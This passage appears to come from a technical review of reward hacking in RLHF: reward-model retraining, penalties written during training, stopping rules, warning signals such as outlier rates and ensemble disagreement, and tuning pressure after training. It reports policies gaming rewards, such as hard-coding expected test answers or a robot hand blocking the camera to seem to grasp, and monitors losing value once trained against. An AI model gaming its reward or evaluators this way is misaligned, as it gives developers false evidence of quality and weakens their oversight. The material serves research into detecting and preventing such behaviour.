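| 14 | 1.0 | 50 | 700 |
| 28 | 0.5 | 19 | 500 |

Three large steps need many labels because the exploit can become 100 times as common within one of them. Going from 3 rounds to 14 saves most of the labels. Further rounds save few, and each requires refitting the reward model. A real reward model would need more than one example to learn the correction, which would raise all these label counts. The calculation also assumes that the labellers recognize the exploit when they see it.

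Gao and colleagues derived an even more favourable formula for retraining in $k$ stages. Under this formula, the peak gold score is $k$ times as high and occurs at $k^2$ times the KL divergence, so four stages would quadruple it. But as leogao noted, even under the formula's idealized assumptions, retraining reduces the errors on unfamiliar responses but not the loss from selecting on random noise.

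### Labels collected during training

Retraining the reward model during the run dates back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The policy kept training while people compared its latest clips and the reward model was updated on their answers.

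Collecting all the labels at the beginning, instead of throughout training, led to poor performance. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues scheduled the labels rather than the pressure. They reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to elapsed time, so each doubling of the run's length received about the same number of labels. They wanted the reward model to be accurate from the start while still correcting it later. A run whose pressure rises late might need more of its labels late instead, because a rare exploit spreads mostly near the end.

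Anthropic applied the idea to chat assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In each round, the team trained the best policy it could, collected comparisons of that policy's responses, and mixed them with the existing data. It then trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing the previous run. To keep the responses varied, it collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

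A controlled experiment tested whether the source of the labels mattered. One policy learned from about 44,000 original comparisons. The other learned from a dataset of the same size, with a third from the newer policies and another third from best-of-$n$ sampling. With all other settings equal, crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. But the labels become harder to learn from as responses improve. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the original comparisons and 67% of those from the newer policies.

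Later papers differ on how often to retrain. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a few large batches of labels because updating a language model takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model incrementally as labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. But it also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to label and changed the reward signal, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in labels came from frequent retraining.

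### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how overoptimization changes from round to round. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the policy had 410 million parameters. In each round, they added one comparison for each of 1,000 instructions, trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They used eight random seeds for most configurations.

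In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those distances, as long as each round's policy started from the supervised model. The KL-reward frontier rose with every round, but the gains shrank after the third and some overoptimization remained.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round this meant four times as much data as in the first, so the improvement didn't come only from fresh labels. The amount of data may have mattered a lot. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, although that threshold may not apply to these models.

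Two other versions kept the dataset at its original size, one by using only the newest comparisons and the other by sampling equally from all rounds. Both improved greatly on the first round and avoided its collapse, which is better evidence that labels on the policy's recent responses help even without a larger dataset. Averaging several rounds' reward models, by score or by weight, did no better than using the latest one, except that score averaging improved substantially with larger reward models.

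### Restart or continue?

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the supervised model worked better than continuing from the current policy, as a gradual schedule does. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while restarted policies trained on similarly sampled data improved every time. The continued policy's responses had also become less varied, so later training had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

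A compromise averaged the weights of the starting point and the previous round's policy, so that training began partway between them. Performance improved steadily and benefited from a larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

This result is evidence against continuing from a damaged policy, but it is much weaker evidence about moderate steps. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so the penalty for a divergence of 200 nats was only 0.02 units of reward, and the first round went well past the peak before any new labels arrived. Wolf and colleagues did not test a small KL budget per round, but they conclude that early stopping matters when a policy continues from the previous round.

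They also connect the loop to a theorem that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a reward model that further retraining would leave unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the policy's responses, and PPO generally violates it. Lower pressure should help with this condition, because in the exact tilt, raising one response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds by 1.6 at $L = 1$ but by 12 at $L = 5$. The theorem still wouldn't guarantee convergence, because it also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

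Restarting also carries a risk, because the labels correct errors that earlier policies exploited and a new policy may exploit others. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing and a pandemic, and the policies performed almost optimally in all three. But the insulin policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so a correction made at one level of optimization pressure may not hold at a higher one.

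### Correcting the reward without new labels

Reweighting the existing labels is cheaper than collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to write. For a pair $(y_1, y_2)$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

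With enough data, fitting the weighted comparisons gives the same reward model as fitting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Reweighting helps when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, since the weights determine where it fits best. But it can't supply a label for an exploit that never appears in the data.

The method alternates between refitting the reward model and training the policy on 100,000 samples, and resets the KL reference at each stage. On Reddit summaries, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a win rate of 73.6% after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three seeds. The 2.8-billion-parameter model gained more, from 47.3% to 75.4%, in a single run. No constant $\beta$ matched the method's trade-off between gold score and KL divergence.

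Most of this gain may come from moving the reference. In single-seed tests on the smaller model, the win rates were:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6 |
| Optimizer and value estimates reset | 60.0 |
| KL reference moved, original reward model | 67.5 |
| Corrected reward model and moved reference, two stages | 68.6 |
| Corrected reward model and moved reference, three stages | 71.7 |

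Correcting the reward added only 1 to 4 points to the benefit of a new reference, and win rates in the main experiment varied by 2 to 3 points between seeds. The weights were also almost equal. The raw weights vary so much that the method raises them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times more probable counts at most 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for moving the reference than for reweighting.

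Longer stages also worked better. Refitting after 100,000 samples gave a higher gold score and a better trade-off with KL divergence than refitting after 25,000 or 50,000. The paper suggests this is because PPO's value estimates start over at each stage and are inaccurate at first. If so, frequent small corrections might work better with a training algorithm that doesn't learn value estimates.

### Penalties written during training

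Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct the reward without refitting the reward model at all. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent responses every five training steps and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the training reward is

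$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\,\times\,(\text{number of penalties that the response triggers})$$

A penalty stays on the list until no sampled response triggers it. Training continues while the first model works, so the corrections don't interrupt the run.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on replies to counseling patients and, separately, on short stories. Outside benchmarks stood in for true reward. "Late" scores are averages over steps 150 to 200:

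| Task and training | Peak benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Dynalize had higher peak scores as well as higher late scores, so stopping earlier would not account for all of the benefit. However, the runs were not matched on KL divergence. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the main counseling results, but scores from a different judge showed a similar late advantage, 4.05 against 3.59.

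The exploits were mostly harmless habits that spread too far. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to include the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the "Okay" habit spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. The method reacts to exploits only after they become visible, so slower training would give it more chances to act before they spread. However, Baldo and colleagues did not vary the pressure.

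They then tested whether training on the discovered exploits would fix the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a penalty-free response with one that triggered at least one penalty, and added them to the original 30,000. A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it too. The policy's benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising, and most of the exploits were different from the first set. Accuracy on the test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so it did not indicate how well either reward model would withstand optimization.

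This was one round of correction followed by another full run, and the preferred responses in the new pairs had to be in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores. The new model could therefore inherit any of the old model's errors that the penalties didn't cover. The result is a strong reason not to treat a single repair as permanent, but it doesn't rule out that repeated repairs at moderate pressure would work.

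*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large training run for agents in which the developers audited the agents' work throughout and fixed the tasks as new shortcuts appeared. A grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, but that figure excludes any shortcuts that the auditors and the grader missed.

### Exploits that people prefer

New labels correct the reward model only where the labellers judge behavior more accurately than it does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior, but a second viewpoint could have exposed it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* makes the general point that human feedback can reward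 any behavior that looks better to evaluators than it is.

Language models that act as labellers can also miss the same flaws as the reward model does. If the labellers in the three-response example also scored the exploit at 2, retraining would never correct the error, and true reward at $L = 5$ would stay at −0.19. Simulated studies can't detect this failure when the same gold model labels the comparisons and measures the result, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments and the main tests of off-policy correction.

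## Can reward hacking be noticed early enough to hold the pressure there?

Developers can often catch reward hacking before it takes over, but a slow schedule alone doesn't ensure this. They also have to check often enough for how fast the pressure rises, and they need a measure of quality that training doesn't reward directly. Saving earlier versions of the policy, or choosing the pressure after training, gives much of the same protection without a slow schedule.

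### Stopping before true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree, so it can be applied without measuring true reward during the run.

The rule applies to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which each action earns a reward and affects the next situation. We can describe any policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat sides, and every reward function defines a direction through it. The angle $\theta$ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures their disagreement.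 When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

An optimizer that always takes the steepest route starts by moving straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and follow that side. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance, and at some turn true reward may begin to fall.

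Suppose the path currently makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is then at most $\varphi + \theta$ away from the path, so true reward can't fall while this sum is below 90 degrees. That condition is the same as $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$, and $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy's current slope divided by its steepest possible slope. The rule is therefore to stop when

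$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible slope}$$

If the angle is at most 30 degrees, the run stops when the slope falls below half its maximum. If the angle may be as large as 60 degrees, it stops when the slope falls below 87% of its maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the policy at the stopping point has the best guaranteed true reward of any policy on the path.

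The guarantee sacrifices a lot of potential improvement because it covers every true reward within the angle. Continuing past the stopping point would lower at least one of these candidate rewards but still raise most of them. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the paper bounds the shortfall from the best possible policy by $D - d\cos\theta$, where $D$ is the greatest distance across the solid and $d$ is the distance from the starting policy to the stopping point. For a run that stops at the first side it reaches, this bound holds because no policy can beat the starting policy by more than $D$, and the straight move has already gained $d\cos\theta$.

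Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. They built each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. This figure depends on the blends they chose, so it isn't an estimate for learned reward models. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. In the other 80.7% of results, the fully optimized policy was the best on the path, so stopping early could not have helped.

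The rule would be hard to use with a language model. In the three-response example, subtracting the averages leaves a proxy of $(-1, 0, 1)$ and a true reward of $(0, 1, -1)$. These are 120 degrees apart, so the rule would forbid even the first step, although true reward rises almost fivefold before it peaks. The angle gives the exploit as much weight as the ordinary response, while the correlation of 0.95 reflects how rarely the reference policy produces the exploit. For a real model, the angle would depend mostly on nonsense texts that the model almost never writes. If the guessed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

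### How suddenly does hacking begin?

The best-known early evidence of abrupt change comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. More capable agents earned less true reward under five of the nine, and in four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behavior. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

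These jumps mostly appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they don't show how quickly a single policy changes. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training in the Atari game, true reward first rose with the proxy and then declined.

More recent experiments follow single training runs. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hardly ever hacked at first could discover an exploit and rapidly amplify it. In one of their programming tasks, the model could see the example tests and needed to pass only those to earn full reward. At first, most of its hacks were faulty programs that happened to pass. Programs with the expected answers written directly into them were much rarer but eventually dominated, so a developer who tracked only the most common early hacks would have missed them.

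Under the exact tilt, a rare exploit also stays almost invisible for most of the rise in pressure, then spreads quickly.

### Slow in steps can still be fast in pressure

A schedule that lowers $\beta$ by equal amounts is slow only in appearance, because the pressure is $1/\beta$ and most of its rise comes at the end. Consider an exploit with a reference probability of one in a million and a proxy advantage of 1. Suppose that $\beta$ goes from 1 to 0.05 over 1,000 steps and the policy keeps up with the optimum. The exploit's share of responses is then:

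| Step | $\beta$ falls by equal amounts | $1/\beta$ rises by equal amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0007% | 3.5% |
| 600 | 0.001% | 20% |
| 700 | 0.002% | 62% |
| 800 | 0.006% | 92% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If a developer reads 100 responses every 100 steps, the sample at step 500 has a 97% chance of including the exploit under the schedule in the last column. Under the other schedule, the sample at step 900 has only a 9% chance, and by the next check the exploit has taken over. A real policy lags behind the optimum, which would spread the exploit's rise over more steps, but it still makes sense to space checks by pressure or KL divergence instead of by training steps.

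Reading responses is also more sensitive than tracking an average score, provided readers recognize the exploit. Suppose the exploit lowers a response's true reward by 2 units and graders' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If 3.5% of responses use the exploit, the average drops by only 0.07. Graders would have to score about 1,600 responses from each of two checkpoints for that drop to equal two standard errors, and improvement elsewhere could still hide it.

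Forecasts could help developers decide when to check more often. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter one. Their predictions of the median were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs of the larger model. They also predicted the step by which hacking would have taken over in a fifth of runs, which is a more cautious guide for a single run.

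Saved checkpoints further weaken the case for a slow schedule. A developer who discovers the hack late wastes some computation but can return to an earlier policy. The checkpoints still have to be saved at small increments of optimization pressure, and going back can't undo anything an agent has done outside its training environment.

### An outside judge

The most direct way to notice reward hacking is to have a stronger model, or people, score a sample of the policy's responses. This works only if training doesn't optimize that score and the judge doesn't share the learned reward's errors.

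In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) regularly asked GPT-4 to compare the policy with the supervised model it started from. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, the policy's win rate declined markedly late in training, so the comparison revealed damage that the proxy reward missed. But they had no gold reward, so the experiment can't show how closely GPT-4's judgments matched true quality.

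A stronger judge may not be independent of the training judge. In the earlier experiment with invented refusals, the training judge had learned to imitate the gold judge, and the exploit worked on both.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that measures used for early stopping come under optimization pressure too. That pressure is usually much weaker than if the measure were part of the reward. If a developer uses a noisy judge to pick the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Scoring the winner again on fresh responses removes this bias, but not any bias in the judge itself.

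### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can train several reward models and measure how much their scores for the same response differ. High disagreement suggests the response is unlike the training data. This measure can't detect an error that all the models have learned, such as a preference for long answers. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, disagreement also rose for policies whose responses were closer to the reward model's data, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean hacking has begun.

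Miao and colleagues give indirect evidence about what happens when training responds to disagreement. They trained policies on several versions of an ensemble and had GPT-4 compare each with a policy trained on their own reward model, InfoRM. The table shows each version's score against InfoRM on prompts asking for help, counting a tie as half a win:

| Reward used in training | Llama 2 7B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
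|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 28 | 17 | 21 | 40 |
| Ensemble average | 33 | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Lowest score in the ensemble | 37 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 33 | 35 | 37 | 41 |

All the ensembles did better than a single reward model. With the two Llama models, penalizing disagreement did about as well as simple averaging, but with Mistral and Qwen it did clearly worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out errors. The comparison doesn't test whether a rise in disagreement would have been a good signal to stop raising the pressure.

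### Outliers inside the reward model

InfoRM was designed partly to provide a warning signal. It passes each response through a compressed internal representation, which it trains to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Miao and colleagues compute the average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of this representation $s$ over the supervised model's responses, then measure how far each new response lies from them:

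$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the supervised model's responses vary little. If those responses follow a normal distribution, a standard statistical test gives the chance of a distance at least this large. The warning signal, called MOP, is the share of responses for which that chance is below a threshold such as 1%.

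MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with an ordinary reward model. Outliers also became more common, but this isn't separate evidence because MOP counts outliers. Better evidence comes from four models and fifteen datasets, where responses GPT-4 identified as hacks were consistently much further from the centre than normal ones. GPT-4 was used to check for known problems such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point, so the result doesn't show that MOP would detect a new kind of exploit.

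The pattern also depended on InfoRM. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacks. A developer therefore can't simply add this test to any existing reward model, but could use InfoRM to monitor a policy trained on another reward.

An outlier may, in principle, be much better than anything the supervised model wrote, and a fluent exploit may resemble ordinary responses closely enough to escape notice. Pan and colleagues had similar trouble with detectors that measured how far an agent's actions differed from a trusted agent's. Each performed little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. A rise in MOP is therefore a good reason to read some responses before raising the pressure further. So is a rise in the gradient norm, which Ackermann and colleagues observed when hacking began.

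### When the warning signal enters the reward

Once training penalizes a warning signal, a low reading becomes weak evidence that the policy isn't reward hacking. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, and MOP stayed low throughout training. The penalty directly discourages the distance that MOP uses, so MOP would stay low whether or not true quality improved.

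GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence that the penalty helped. With Llama 2 on prompts that tested harmlessness, GPT-4 rated the penalized InfoRM policy better 39% of the time and the unpenalized one better 16% of the time, and the rest were ties. On prompts asking for help, where InfoRM alone had removed the visible hacking, the figures were 28% and 24%.

Other attempts to train against warning signals had mixed results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalized responses that simple monitors flagged, but reward hacking still occurred in most runs. A monitor's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), reward shaping with frozen monitors kept hacking low across three seeds,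 although direct penalties were less reliable. After training, the monitors could still recognize nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses, but that test didn't include new responses written by the trained models.

These results support keeping at least one good signal out of the reward and using it only to decide when to hold the pressure or go back. A schedule that reacts to the signal many times still selects, to some extent, for policies that score well on it, so the final policy needs a separate evaluation.

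### Choosing the pressure after training

Developers can also avoid having to notice hacking in time by varying the pressure when the model responds. The simplest way is best-of-$n$ sampling, where a larger $n$ means more pressure. Khalaf and colleagues call the best value the *hacking threshold* and calculate it from a single set of responses with both proxy and true scores. Let $u$ be a response's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and $v(u)$ the average true reward at that percentile. The highest of $n$ percentiles has density $n\,u^{n-1}$, so the expected true reward is

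$$f(n) = \int_0^1 v(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The HedgeTune algorithm finds where the slope of this curve is zero. The curve can have more than one peak, so plotting all of it is safer and requires no further labels.

In the three-response example, best-of-$n$ produces an ordinary response with probability $0.899^n$ and the exploit with probability $1-0.999^n$:

| $n$ | Exploit (%) | Expected true reward |
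|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| 38 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63 | −0.26 |

Best-of-$n$ peaks at 0.91, far above the tilt's 0.49. Its higher KL divergence, 2.19 nats instead of 1.19, doesn't explain the difference, because $n = 13$ already gives 0.72 at about 1.18 nats. Best-of-$n$ does better here because it uses only the ranking, so how much the proxy overrates the exploit doesn't matter. An exploit with probability $p$ can make up at most about $np$ of the chosen responses. At $n = 38$, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear at most once in about 26,000 answers. The disadvantage is that the model has to write $n$ responses for every answer.

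Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with small proxy reward models and a larger gold model, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a value of $n$ near the peak. When the proxy was wrong from the start, the best choice was the reference policy.

They also tuned *soft best-of-$n$*, which picks one of the $n$ responses at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only about the 5% of responses it scored highest, this raised true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also found that softer selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

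Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, vary the KL strength of a policy that has already been trained. If $\pi_\beta$ is the exact optimum for $\beta$, then the optimum for $\beta/\lambda$ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A $\lambda$ below 1 moves the policy back towards the reference, and a $\lambda$ above 1 moves it further away. In the three-response example, a policy trained to $L = 5$ has a true reward of −0.19, but mixing it with the reference at $\lambda = 0.57$ recovers the peak of 0.49.

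For real text, their method, DeRa, combines the two models' scores for each next token, with weight $\lambda$ on the trained model and $1-\lambda$ on the reference. This is an approximation because it rescales the probabilities at every token and so can't account for how the rest of the response will turn out. It also roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the same mixture.

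Liu and colleagues trained a summarization policy with a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, then tried strengths from 0.2 to 0.01 without further training. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The results agreed closely with those of policies retrained at each strength, and both showed that a weaker penalty than the original would have been better. In a simpler test that rewarded only the length of a summary, summaries got worse as the length reward rose. Trying a range of strengths can therefore reveal overoptimization if the developer measures quality separately from the reward.

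DeRa is less reliable for predicting whether a stronger training run would hack. Raising $\lambda$ amplifies changes that the policy has already learned. If the original run never sampled a rare exploit, the mixture may look safe at a pressure where a new run would find the exploit. A developer who uses the sweep to pick a smaller $\beta$ and then retrains still has to check the new policy for hacking.
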